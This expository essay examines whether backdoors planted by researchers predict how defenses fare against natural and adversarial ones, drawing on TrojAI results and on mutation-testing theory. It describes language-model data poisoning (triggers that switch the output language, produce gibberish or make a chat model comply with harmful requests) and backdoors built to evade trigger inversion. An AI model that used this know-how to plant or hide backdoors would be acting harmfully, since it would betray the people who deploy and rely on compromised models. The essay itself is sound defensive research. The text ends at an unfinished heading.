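# Do planted backdoors predict how defenses fare against natural and adversarial ones?

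## How backdoor defenses are tested

A backdoor in a neural network, often called a trojan, is a behavior that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a sticker, a word, an object or a whole context. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor. Most organizations download a model, pay a company to train one, or train on text and images from the public web, and each of these routes gives a stranger a chance to tamper. Researchers have developed two kinds of defense. Detection methods check whether a model has a backdoor, and removal methods change the model so that the backdoor no longer works.

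Researchers who test backdoor defenses almost always plant the backdoors themselves. They choose a trigger, train it into a model, run the defense, and compare the outcome with what they planted. The resulting score is good evidence about similar backdoors, but it may not be evidence about other kinds. Some backdoors arise by accident, and others are built by adversaries who have read the papers on defenses and designed the backdoor to survive them. The owner of a model with an unknown history has to worry about both, and above all about removing a hidden behavior that nobody has found.

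### A sticker and a change of language

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They used a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. Tampering with training data like this is called data poisoning. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. To match the false labels, this network had to treat the square as decisive.

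The poisoned network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned one, so a customer who tested it only on such photographs would not have noticed a problem. But it classified 90.3% of stop signs with yellow squares on them as speed-limit signs. The team then put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

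The field's two basic measures are clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly, and attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor behavior appears. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without reducing clean accuracy.

The same attack works on language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and mixed poisoned passages into its training text. The model still wrote English, but switched to German when the trigger appeared. Clean accuracy here meant the share of untriggered outputs that stayed in one language. The paper added a third measure, near-trigger accuracy, which tests whether the backdoor stays inactive when a prompt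 contains a string that only resembles the trigger.

In another experiment, they trained models from scratch to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). For models of every size they tried, up to 13 billion weights, 250 such documents were enough. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Because text can be more or less garbled, they measured how improbable the output became and set a threshold for success. For a third backdoor, which made a chat model comply with harmful requests, they had another language model judge the answers. An ASR therefore always depends on a rule for what counts as the behavior, which is trivial to set for a speed-limit label but much harder for free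 text.

### TrojAI and the main families of defense

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, has run a long test of such defenses called TrojAI. It announced the program in February 2019 and started work the following year. IARPA's program description, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that a saboteur has trained to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The program began with detection and added removal in 2022. Its test teams, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Roughly half had backdoors. Research teams submitted software, and NIST ran it on models withheld from them. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and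 colleagues, 2026), appeared in January 2026 and covers the four families of defense relevant here.

Weight analysis inspects the trained weights without running the model. The analyst computes summary statistics for each layer, such as means, extremes and singular values, and trains a small classifier on them to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The method is fast, but it gives only the probability that a model is backdoored, not the trigger. The classifier's training set must also include models with deliberately planted backdoors.

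Trigger inversion works backward from the model's answers to the input that would cause them. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, write the stamping of a patch onto an image $x$ as

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the pattern, the mask $m$ is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 where the image shows through, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The defender does not know $m$ or $\delta$, and so searches for a pair that pushes many different images to one label, repeating the search for each label. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the defender has probably found a backdoor. As Reese and colleagues point out, the search assumes a trigger that is small and consistent.

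Input filtering acts on the inputs and leaves the model unchanged. Some filters reject suspicious inputs. STRIP, for example, blends other images into the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. An answer that stays the same suggests a trigger, because triggers tend to override the rest of the image. Other filters try to clean the input, for instance by blurring an image enough to remove a fine-grained trigger.

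Model correction changes the weights. In fine-tuning, the defender trains the model further on clean data, hoping it will lose the backdoor. In pruning, the defender deletes neurons that seem to matter only for the trigger. TrojAI scored filters and corrections together as "mitigation", but strictly speaking only correction can remove a backdoor, because a filter leaves it in the model.

In all these families, planted backdoors are often used to train a defense as well as to test it. One TrojAI filter was trained on 288 image networks, half of them backdoored by the program's own test team, and then tested on a later set of image networks from the same team. A good result on that test shows that the filter generalizes within one team's way of planting backdoors, which is narrower than generalizing to whatever an unknown attacker might do.

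### A benchmark run, and the step that drops out

The removal rounds of TrojAI illustrate the usual procedure clearly. The evaluator first trains models, some with a backdoor and some without, and sets aside ordinary test inputs and test inputs that carry the trigger. The evaluator then gives the defender a model, perhaps with a little data, without saying whether it has a backdoor. The defender tries to remove any backdoor and returns the model. The evaluator runs both sets of inputs through the returned model and compares the results with those from before the treatment.

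TrojAI combined the two comparisons into a single score, which it named fidelity:

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a planted backdoor works on 95% of triggered images and the model classifies 90% of ordinary images correctly. After treatment, the figures are 5% and 87%. The first fraction, the drop in attack success rate (ASR) divided by the original ASR, is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The second, the accuracy after treatment divided by the accuracy before, is 0.87/0.90, or about 0.97. Fidelity is their product, 0.92. A defense that brings the ASR to zero by ruining the model therefore scores poorly, because accuracy falls too. A defense that does nothing scores zero on a backdoored model. For models without a backdoor, the evaluators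 set the first fraction to 1, so that only lost accuracy counts. For language models, they replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In the image round, a simple pruning method reached 0.52, while the filter trained on 288 networks reached 0.79.

Scoring a detection round requires a record of which models are backdoored, but no triggered inputs. The detector gives each model a probability of being backdoored, and the evaluator computes the ROC-AUC, which is how often a backdoored model gets a higher probability than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

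Evaluators also choose which backdoors to test. In one language-model round, TrojAI admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. The rule is sensible for a controlled experiment, since results are hard to interpret when a backdoor hardly works. But the benchmark therefore contains strong backdoors by design, while backdoors outside it need not meet that threshold.

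An owner who applies the same correction to a downloaded model without knowing the trigger cannot compute the full fidelity formula. Its first fraction depends entirely on triggered inputs, which the owner cannot make. The second fraction looks the same whether the correction erased a backdoor, left it untouched, or had nothing to erase. Clean accuracy does not help, because a backdoor by definition does not show up in it. Detection has a similar gap, because nobody has confirmed labels for models found in the wild. A benchmark can withhold the trigger from the defender, as in real use, but the evaluator needs it to compute the score. This is why removal is so hard to confirm outside the laboratory.

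### Planted, natural and adversarial backdoors

A planted backdoor is one that researchers put into a model to score a defense against it. The yellow square, the switch to German and all of the TrojAI backdoors above are planted.

A natural backdoor is an exploitable, trigger-like weakness in a model whose training nobody tampered with. Tao and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in models downloaded from public collections. In one unpoisoned classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, inserting the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of the test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. Reese and colleagues describe the same phenomenon using the example of a model that has only seen cows on grass and so learns to rely on the grass. In part of their report, they prefer the term "natural vulnerability"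 because "trojan" implies intent. Natural backdoors also make the labels in a detection benchmark ambiguous, because "clean" means only that the evaluators planted nothing.

An adversarial backdoor comes from someone who expects a defense and tries to defeat it. For example, one TrojAI team designed an attack to get past trigger inversion, and it succeeded. A backdoor planted by researchers therefore counts as adversarial if they optimized it against a defense. Most builders in the literature have not done this. *SoK*, a survey of 183 defense papers by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), found that researchers almost never test a defense against an attacker who knows it.

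The literature uses "natural backdoor" in two senses. In Tao and colleagues' sense, the weakness itself is natural, while in the other sense only the trigger is. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to search existing image collections such as ImageNet for everyday objects that already appear next to the things a model should classify. A researcher can then relabel those photographs and train a backdoor that responds to the object. This backdoor is planted, because the false labels are deliberate. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which eight of the sixteen backdoors had "natural feature" triggers, such as a fork or a potted plant, but the organizers had trained in all sixteen. Catching one of those eight shows that a defense can handle a more realistic trigger, but not whether it can catch a backdoor that arose by itself. From here on, "natural backdoor" has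 only the first sense.

### Four claims a score might support

Whether planted backdoors predict how defenses fare against natural and adversarial ones depends on what one wants to predict. It helps to separate four claims, whose names here are not standard terms.

- A level claim is that the success rate itself carries over: a defense that cuts the ASR to 5% on planted backdoors also cuts it to about 5% on natural ones.
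- A ranking claim is that the order of defenses carries over: if pruning beats fine-tuning on planted backdoors, it also beats fine-tuning on adversarial ones.
- An improvement claim is that a gain carries over: if a new version of a defense removes more planted backdoors than the old version did, it also removes more natural ones, though perhaps not by the same margin.
- A screening claim is that failure carries over: a defense that cannot remove the yellow-square backdoor will not remove one that a skilled adversary has hidden, so testers can discard it early.

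The level claim is the strongest of the four. If it held for every defense, the other three would follow, but they can also hold without it. For example, if every defense left the ASR 30 points higher on natural backdoors than on planted ones, the levels measured on planted backdoors would be wrong for natural ones, but the rankings and improvements would still be right. Screening can work even when rankings don't hold, because it requires only that defenses that fail the easy test also fail the hard one. It doesn't predict how the defenses that pass will fare.

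## The theory of using planted faults in place of real ones

Software testers faced the same problem in the 1970s. They wanted to judge their tests by the share of a program's bugs that the tests caught, but they could not count the bugs nobody had found, so they began to plant their own. Mutation testing uses planted faults to measure how good the tests are, and fault seeding uses them to estimate how many real faults remain. Both methods depend on some relation between planted faults and real ones, and the researchers who developed them stated what that relation must be. Their theory concerns ordinary programs, so applying it to backdoors is an analogy that holds only as far as the theory's assumptions have counterparts in neural networks.

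### Nearly correct programs and the coupling effect

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as replacing `<` with `<=`. The tester runs the same tests on all of them, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that give a different result from the original on at least one test. Testers try to leave out mutants whose change never affects the output, since no test could detect them.

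DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, observed that tests that uncover simple errors are often good at uncovering much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. Using planted faults also relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, which says that programmers write code that is correct or close to it. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) formalized both ideas in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*.

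Let $P$ be the program, and let $\Phi$ be the set of programs close to it. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, either $P$ or some program in $\Phi$ is correct. Suppose $P$ gives the right answer on every input in a test set, and every program in $\Phi$ that behaves differently from $P$ gives a different answer from $P$ on at least one of those inputs. Then $P$ must be correct. If it were wrong, some program $Q$ in $\Phi$ would be correct, and $Q$ would disagree with $P$ on at least one test input. But both would give the right answer on every test input, so they cannot disagree.

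$\Phi$ is usually far too large to check, so the tester checks only a small subset of it, the mutants. The tester then relies on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests that rule out the mutants will also rule out the rest of $\Phi$.

*Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (The Shape of Code, 2021) criticizes the inference, sometimes drawn from the competent programmer hypothesis, that mutants look like real mistakes. Code can be nearly correct without its errors being one-symbol slips. Gay and Salahirad, in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, agree that mutants and real faults look quite different, since real faults often span several lines. The case for using mutants therefore depends mostly on coupling, which means that the tests that catch a mutant also catch the real fault, even if the two don't look alike.

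### A five-line example

Suppose a museum charges visitors under 18 a price of 5 and everyone else 10.

```
def ticket(age):
    price = 10
    if age < 18:
        price = 5
    return price
```

A mutation tool changes `age < 18` to `age <= 18` in a ticket-pricing function, which makes the price wrong only for 18-year-olds. Separately, a programmer misreads the pricing rule and writes `age < 21`, which makes the price wrong at 18, 19 and 20. Test A checks the price for a 40-year-old and test B checks it for an 18-year-old, and both should return 10. The mutant and the misreading both pass test A and fail test B. The mutant is coupled to the real fault because any test that detects the mutant must use age 18 and therefore also detects the misreading. A team that added test B only to catch the mutant would also catch an error it hadn't anticipated.

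The reverse does not hold, since a test at age 20 catches the misreading but misses the mutant. A team that threw out that test for missing the mutant would lose a useful one. Screening treats failure on a planted fault as a sign of failure on real ones, so the planted fault should be easier to catch than the real ones. Coupling instead carries success over from planted faults to real ones, and it helps if the planted fault is harder to catch. An easy planted backdoor, such as a bright yellow square, can therefore support screening but gives little reason to expect that success will carry over.

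Suppose a dishonest employee now adds the line `if age == 73: price = 0` before the last one. Tests A and B still pass. The program is only one line away from a correct one, so it meets the competent programmer hypothesis. A tester who has the source code can still catch the new line, because the mutation tool will also produce a copy with that line deleted. The copy differs from the program only at age 73, so the tester has to try age 73 to tell them apart, and will see the free ticket. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, states the general rule that tests must run every statement to catch every mutant made by deleting a statement. This method doesn't work on a neural network, because the backdoor is stored in the same weights as everything else, and no tool can list the network's statements and delete them one at a time.

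### When coupling should hold

Budd and colleagues proved that coupling always holds for some very simple kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, a list of rules such as "if the customer is new and the order is large, ask for a deposit". Each rule marks each condition as yes, no or "don't care", and each mutant changes one "don't care" to a yes or a no. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules has 200 entries, so it has at most 400 mutants, and at most 400 tests can catch them all. Budd and colleagues proved that those tests also rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions, even though the table has more than a million possible inputs.

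The proof requires every rule to lead to a different set of actions, and a counterexample from Budd and colleagues shows that the result can fail without this requirement. One program acts when conditions 1 and 3 agree, and another acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree. Eight of the sixteen possible inputs are enough to catch all the mutants of the first program, but the second program gives the same answers as the first on those eight and different answers on the rest. Budd and colleagues also proved that an automatic method for producing adequate tests could be used to decide whether two programs are equivalent, which no method can do for ordinary programming languages.

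The evidence for FORTRAN, a real language, came from an experiment. An expert received 11 programs with 25 known errors and tried to write tests that caught all the mutants but missed the errors. The expert failed for 20 of the errors. Tests chosen only to take every branch of the programs would have caught only 8. The 5 errors that got through included the only one in which a programmer had left a clause out of a condition, and mutating existing code gives testers little help in finding such omissions.

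*The Theory of Composite Faults*, by Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, recounts that Jeff Offutt and others found that tests written for mutants with one planted change also caught about 99% of mutants with two or three. Offutt distinguished two effects that people often confuse. The mutation coupling effect is that tests that catch simple mutants also catch complicated ones, and the general coupling effect extends this to faults of any kind. The 99% figure supports only the mutation coupling effect. Similarly, if a defense works on simple planted backdoors and then on elaborate ones, the result is evidence only about planted backdoors.

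Gopinath and colleagues also worked out why complicated faults should rarely escape. Suppose a program passes its input through a function $g$ and then passes the result through a function $h$. A test has caught a fault in $g$. Could a second fault, in $h$, hide the first one from that test? It could only if the faulty $h$ happened to turn the wrong intermediate value into the right final answer. If $h$ has $m$ possible inputs and $n$ possible outputs, there are $n^m$ possible versions of it. Fixing the output for one input leaves $n^{m-1}$ versions, so the chance of masking is

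$$\frac{n^{m-1}}{n^m}=\frac{1}{n}.$$

The second fault hides the first about 0.4% of the time when there are 256 possible outputs, and half the time when the output is yes or no. An earlier model by Wah gave the same figure for a single test, but only for functions whose inputs and outputs come from the same set. Wah also found that coupling weakens as the number of functions in the chain approaches the size of that set.

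Both models treat every possible version of $h$ as equally likely, although some real mistakes are more likely than others. Gopinath and colleagues argue that masking should remain rare among versions close to the correct text, and they found it in under 1% of cases when they combined real faults. Their theory leaves out faults that interact too closely to separate, and they treat such a combination as a new fault. For example, the statement `x, y = y, x` swaps two values. Changing both names on the right gives `x, y = x, y`, which does nothing.

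The theory has a larger gap for backdoors. The $1/n$ result gives the chance that another fault will hide one that some test already catches. Ordinary tests catch no part of a backdoor, so the result doesn't apply. If removing a simple planted backdoor does predict removing a subtle one, the reason must lie in how networks store backdoors, and researchers have to establish that by experiment.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

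Harlan Mills of IBM proposed fault seeding in a 1972 technical report, which the article *Software Quality* describes. One member of a team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for as many faults as they can. If they catch $D_S$ of the $S$ planted faults and also find $D_N$ real ones, the estimated number of real faults is

$$\hat N = D_N \times \frac{S}{D_S}.$$

Suppose a team catches 45 of 50 planted faults and finds 9 real ones. It caught 90% of the planted faults, so it assumes it also caught 90% of the real ones, which would mean the program had 10 and one is still hidden. But the team would see the same numbers if it caught only 30% of real faults, in which case the program had 30 and 21 are still in it.

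Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to put correct confidence limits on Mills's estimate. These limits account for sampling error, which is the smaller problem here. Catching 45 of 50 planted faults is compatible with a true catch rate of roughly 78% to 97% on planted faults, which would put the estimate between about 9 and 12. The estimate of 30 lies far outside that range because it assumes a different catch rate on real faults, which the limits don't account for.

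Biologists use the same method to count fish, and *Fault-Based Testing* explains the danger with a lake that holds chub, which stand for planted faults, and trout, which stand for real ones. Rangers tag 1,000 chub and ask anglers to report what they catch. The tagged share of the catch gives a fair estimate of the number of chub, but not a reliable estimate of the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch. The chapter adds that the estimate loses all justification if the anglers use "special bait" for chub, or if testers design their tests to detect the particular faults they planted.

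The estimate is likely to be too low. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, notes that when some bugs are inherently hard to find, a search finds mainly the easier ones, and the estimate then covers only those. In one of its examples, a program has 1,900 errors of its own, and the search finds 40% of the easy ones, about 17% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The estimate is correct if the planted errors have the same proportions of easy, medium and hard as the program's own, but it falls to about 1,380 if the planted errors are all easy. To match those proportions, the team must know how many of the undiscovered errors are hard.

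### When a scan finds nothing

Fault seeding fails when the search finds no real faults, because with $D_N=0$ the estimate is zero whatever the catch rate. Someone who scans a downloaded model for backdoors usually finds none, and then needs to know how far that clean scan should lower the suspicion that the model has one.

The answer depends on two numbers. The prior probability $p$ is the chance, before the scan, that the model has a backdoor. The sensitivity $s$ is the chance that the scan detects a backdoor if there is one. If the scan never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

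$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{clean scan})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}=\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have backdoors, so $p=0.1$. A scan with $s=0.9$ detects 90 of them. The other 10 are among the 910 models that pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.1% chance of being backdoored. A scan with $s=0.2$ detects only 20 and leaves 80 among the 980 that pass. Passing this scan lowers the chance only from 10% to about 8.2%, although the owner sees the same clean report in both cases.

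The planted benchmark provides $s$. Using it to estimate the remaining risk requires the level claim, that sensitivity measured on planted backdoors carries over to the backdoors the owner has reason to fear. An owner who only wants to choose the better of two scanners can rely on the ranking claim, but that claim is not enough to estimate the remaining risk.

The risk is higher when only some of the backdoors resemble the planted ones. Suppose half of the 100 backdoors do, and the scan detects 90% of those but only 20% of the others. It misses 5 of the first half and 40 of the second. A model that passes the scan then has a 45 in 945 chance of having a backdoor, or about 4.8%, and nearly nine-tenths of that risk comes from the kind that the benchmark left out.

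The arithmetic for removal is similar, except that the owner receives no report. If a treatment disables a share $r$ of backdoors, it lowers the chance that a model has a working backdoor from $p$ to $p(1-r)$. For $p=0.1$, the chance falls to 1% when $r=0.9$ and to 8% when $r=0.2$. Without the trigger, the owner can't observe which value of $r$ applies and has to take it from a benchmark.

### How far the assumptions fit neural networks

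A program's closeness to a correct version helps software testers because it limits the alternatives they must rule out. This closeness has no clear counterpart in neural networks, because nobody wrote the weights by hand and there is no agreed correct set to compare them with. The poisoned traffic-sign network of Gu and colleagues did behave much like an unpoisoned one, but that similarity hid the backdoor. Natural backdoors fit the hypothesis even less well. The film-review classifier that changed its prediction at the word "tomatoes" had not departed from a correct design, since the weakness probably came from the data it was supposed to learn from.

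Equal catchability would mean that a defense catches or removes planted and real backdoors at the same rate, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. *Fault-Based Testing* advises testers to discard mutants that nearly every test catches, because such mutants reveal little about the tests. The TrojAI language-model round, by contrast, admitted only backdoors with very reliable triggers, which are also good targets for trigger inversion. A defense trained on planted backdoors from the same source as the test set, like the TrojAI filter, also has an advantage on planted backdoors that it may not have on real ones.

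When an owner combines defenses, the remaining risk depends on whether their misses are independent. If two scanners each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and their misses are independent, they both miss only 1 of the 100 backdoors in the example, and the risk after two clean scans is about 0.1%. If they miss the same 10, the risk stays at 1.1%. Two scanners that both look for a small, consistent trigger will probably miss many of the same backdoors. The planted cases may not be independent of one another either. If one team backdoors a thousand models with one recipe, the results are closer to one observation about backdoors in general than to a thousand.

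A known population is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. A mutation tool can list every place in a program where one of its changes applies. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, see this as an advantage over collections of past bugs, because developers can tune their tools to a fixed collection and future bugs may not resemble old ones. They also treat the number of undetected mutants as an ordinal measure of the remaining defects. This ranking claim depends on the coupling effect and on the hypothesis that faults lie within a few edits of correct code. For backdoors, nobody has a comparable list of possible triggers and behaviors, or figures on how often each kind occurs in the models people download.

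Better surveys could in principle fill part of that gap for natural backdoors, but not for adversarial ones, because an adversary chooses the fault. Suppose a defense detects 95% of nine kinds of backdoor and 10% of a tenth kind. Its average sensitivity is 86.5%, and with $p=0.1$ a clean scan would seem to leave a risk of about 1.5%. An attacker who has read the results will use the tenth kind, and the risk is then 9.1%. The expert in Budd and colleagues' experiment knew the errors and chose the worst tests for finding them, but could not change the errors. A backdoor attacker instead faces a fixed defense and chooses the fault it is worst at detecting. That fault may be of an eleventh kind that no benchmark contains, and under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors are provably undetectable.

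## Studies comparing mutants with real software faults

Software projects keep records of the bugs their developers fixed, so researchers can check whether tests that detect mutants also detect real faults. They run a set of tests on the program as it stood just before a repair to see whether any test detects the bug, then plant mutants in the repaired program and run the same tests again. Several teams have done this since the 1990s, all with ordinary programs. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some teams compared average detection rates, others compared correlations across many sets of tests, and others matched single faults with single mutants.

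### One C program and two conclusions

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) used eight C programs. Space, a program from the European Space Agency, had 5,905 lines of code and 38 known real faults. The other seven, the Siemens programs, had between 137 and 513 lines each. Ten people had planted their faults by hand, trying to make them as realistic as possible.

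Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs by replacing constants and operators, negating conditions and deleting statements. For each program they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests from a large pool, and recorded the shares of mutants and faults each set caught. On Space, the median set caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. On the Siemens programs, the sets caught on average 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the hand-planted faults, with an average gap of 22 percentage points. They concluded that mutants gave results representative of real faults, and that hand-planted faults were harder to detect than real ones.

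The second conclusion needs qualification. A randomly chosen test caught a real Space fault about 14% of the time and a hand-planted Siemens fault about 3.5% of the time, so the Siemens faults were harder to detect. But the researchers who first assembled the Siemens faults had discarded every fault that 350 or more tests detected, about 38% of the candidates, and another 18% for being too hard. Andrews and colleagues report this filter as a sign that the remaining faults were unrepresentative. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from the selection rather than from planting the faults by hand. Differences between the programs may also have contributed, since none of the eight had both real and hand-planted faults. The TrojAI language-model round also selected its planted cases by strength, though we can't infer from the Siemens programs how much that changed its scores.

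Namin and Kakarla (2011) repeated the Space experiment with a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and the detection of real faults. This is compatible with the earlier result from Andrews and colleagues, who had shown that the two agree on average. Suppose one set of tests catches 70% of the mutants and 80% of the real faults, and another catches 80% of the mutants and 70% of the real faults. Both averages are 75%, but the set with the higher mutation score catches fewer real faults. In the data from Andrews and colleagues, the share of real faults that a set caught ranged from 53% to 97%, while mutation scores ranged only from 65% to 82%, so a single set's score could reveal little about how many real faults it would catch. Some of the spread in real-fault detection is chance, since there were only 38 real faults.

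Namin and Kakarla also tested five small Java classes in which graduate students had planted faults by hand, and found a considerably stronger correlation with mutation scores there. Without Space, their result would have been reassuring, but it would only have compared one kind of artificial fault with another.

### 357 faults in Java programs

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) made a much larger comparison in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five open-source Java programs, totaling 321,000 lines of code, and found 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They kept the 357 faults for which the code still compiled, a test reproduced the bug, and they could separate the repair from unrelated edits. Several later studies took their faults from this collection, called Defects4J.

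Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The team therefore compared each program's tests with and without the bug-exposing test. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the set that catches the bug should also catch more mutants. It did in 362 of 480 comparisons, or 75%. (Some bugs had more than one such test.)

Code coverage explains part of the link between mutants and faults. A new test may run code that no earlier test had run, and it will then catch mutants there whether or not they have anything to do with the bug. Of the 222 tests that reached new code, 94% caught additional mutants (28 on average), compared with 59% of the 258 tests that did not (2 on average). The link remains after correcting for coverage, but it is considerably weaker than the first figure suggests.

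Of the 357 faults, 262 (73%) were coupled to at least one mutant. The team read through the other 95 and found that a better mutation tool could have helped with 32, about a tenth of all the faults. In some of these, developers had swapped two arguments of the same type or searched for the first dot in a name when they needed the last. The remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults, had no obvious corresponding mutation. In 37 of these, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to modify or rewrite it.

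Other uncoupled faults showed up only on unusual inputs. One program needed to check whether either of two numbers was zero, and the developer had written `u * v == 0`. This check usually works, but a computer can round the product of two tiny nonzero numbers to zero, and the program then gives the wrong answer.

Seven of the uncoupled faults were extra code that the developers had to delete. The dishonest employee's free ticket for 73-year-olds is such a fault, and a tester can expose it by deleting the extra line. The extra code was already gone from the repaired programs in which Just and colleagues planted their mutants, so no mutant could delete it. Whether such a fault counts as coupled can therefore depend on which version of the program the researcher mutates.

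Their measure of coupling is also weaker than the idea it is meant to test. It counts a real fault as coupled if the test that exposed the fault also caught a mutant that the older tests had missed, but a developer trying to catch that mutant might write a different test. Suppose the museum's only test checks the price for a 10-year-old, and a mutant changes the adult price from 10 to 0. If the real fault is that a programmer wrote `age < 21`, a new test at age 20 catches both the mutant and the fault, so the fault counts as coupled. But a test at age 40 would also have caught the mutant, and it would have missed the fault. The 73% is the share of faults for which mutants could have led a developer to the right test, though they might not have.

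The team tested the broader relation with 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests. For 194 faults, some of these sets caught the fault and others missed it. To control for how much code each set ran, the team compared each pair of sets using only mutants in code that both had run. For 182 of the 194 faults, the sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores. By the usual standard, the effect was large for every program except Closure, a compiler. Depending on the program, a set that caught a fault had a higher mutation score than one that missed it 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

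### The dispute over test-suite size

Papadakis and colleagues (2018) argued that the correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection comes mostly from the number of tests. They used 231 of the Defects4J faults and, separately, four C programs. For each fault, they pooled all the available tests and drew thousands of random sets from the pool. When the sets varied in size, mutation scores correlated moderately to strongly with catching the real fault. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was weak or negligible.

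The number of tests in a set can produce a correlation between mutation score and fault detection even when mutants have nothing to do with real faults. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of catching any given mutant and, independently, a 5% chance of catching a certain real fault. A set of 10 tests then catches about 40% of the mutants, because $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$, and has the same chance of catching the fault. For a set of 50 tests, both figures are about 92%. Across a mix of small and large sets, those with higher mutation scores will therefore catch the fault more often. Among sets of exactly 10 tests, mutation scores differ only by chance, and those differences are unrelated to whether a set catches the fault, so the correlation disappears.

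Papadakis and colleagues also found that fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real faults. Yet among test sets of the same size, those with the highest mutation scores caught more real faults than randomly chosen ones. This is consistent with a weak correlation. Suppose that, among test sets of the same size, the higher-scoring half catch a fault 60% of the time and the lower-scoring half 40% of the time. The correlation between being in the higher-scoring half and catching the fault is only 0.2, which most researchers would call weak, but the higher-scoring sets catch the fault 50% more often.

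*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) reviews this dispute and an older one about code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. One study of 250 Java projects found that, once coverage was known, the number of tests did not improve predictions of fault detection. Another, which sampled 31,000 sets of tests from five projects, found that the correlation between coverage and fault detection shrank when the sets were of equal size. Both studies used mutants to stand for faults. According to the review, hundreds of papers cite these studies, many without mentioning the contradictions.

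They conclude that test set size is not a confounder and that experimenters should not hold it fixed, a procedure they call unrealistic. A confounder is an outside factor that influences both of the things being compared. A developer who wants a better mutation score looks at a mutant that the tests miss, writes a test for it, and moves on to the next, so the test set grows along the way instead of having its size chosen in advance. The extra tests are then part of how working through mutants leads to finding faults, and holding their number constant removes some of the effect the analysis was supposed to measure.

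Holding size fixed can also weaken the correlation by narrowing the range of mutation scores. Random sets of equal size from the same pool tend to have very similar scores. In the Space experiment, half of the 5,000 sets of 100 tests scored between 74% and 77%. A three-point difference is little help in predicting which set will catch a particular fault, even if a thirty-point difference would be.

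This reply leaves the question about size open. Chen and colleagues built test sets for the same 231 faults, aiming either for full code coverage or to catch every mutant. They chose tests at random and added those that raised the score. The sets aimed at mutants caught more real faults, but they were also much larger, so the same number of random tests might have done as well. Chen and colleagues propose treating size as a covariate, which means the statistical model accounts for it while the sets keep the sizes they naturally reach.

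The right analysis depends on the decision. The weak correlation matters when choosing between two existing sets of 100 tests, because a small lead in mutation score is a poor reason to prefer one of them. For deciding whether to write more tests for surviving mutants, the top-scoring sets are more relevant, since they found more faults even at equal size. Comparisons of backdoor removal can have a similar problem if the treatment that removes more is simply the one that changes the model more.

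### High-priority bugs at Google

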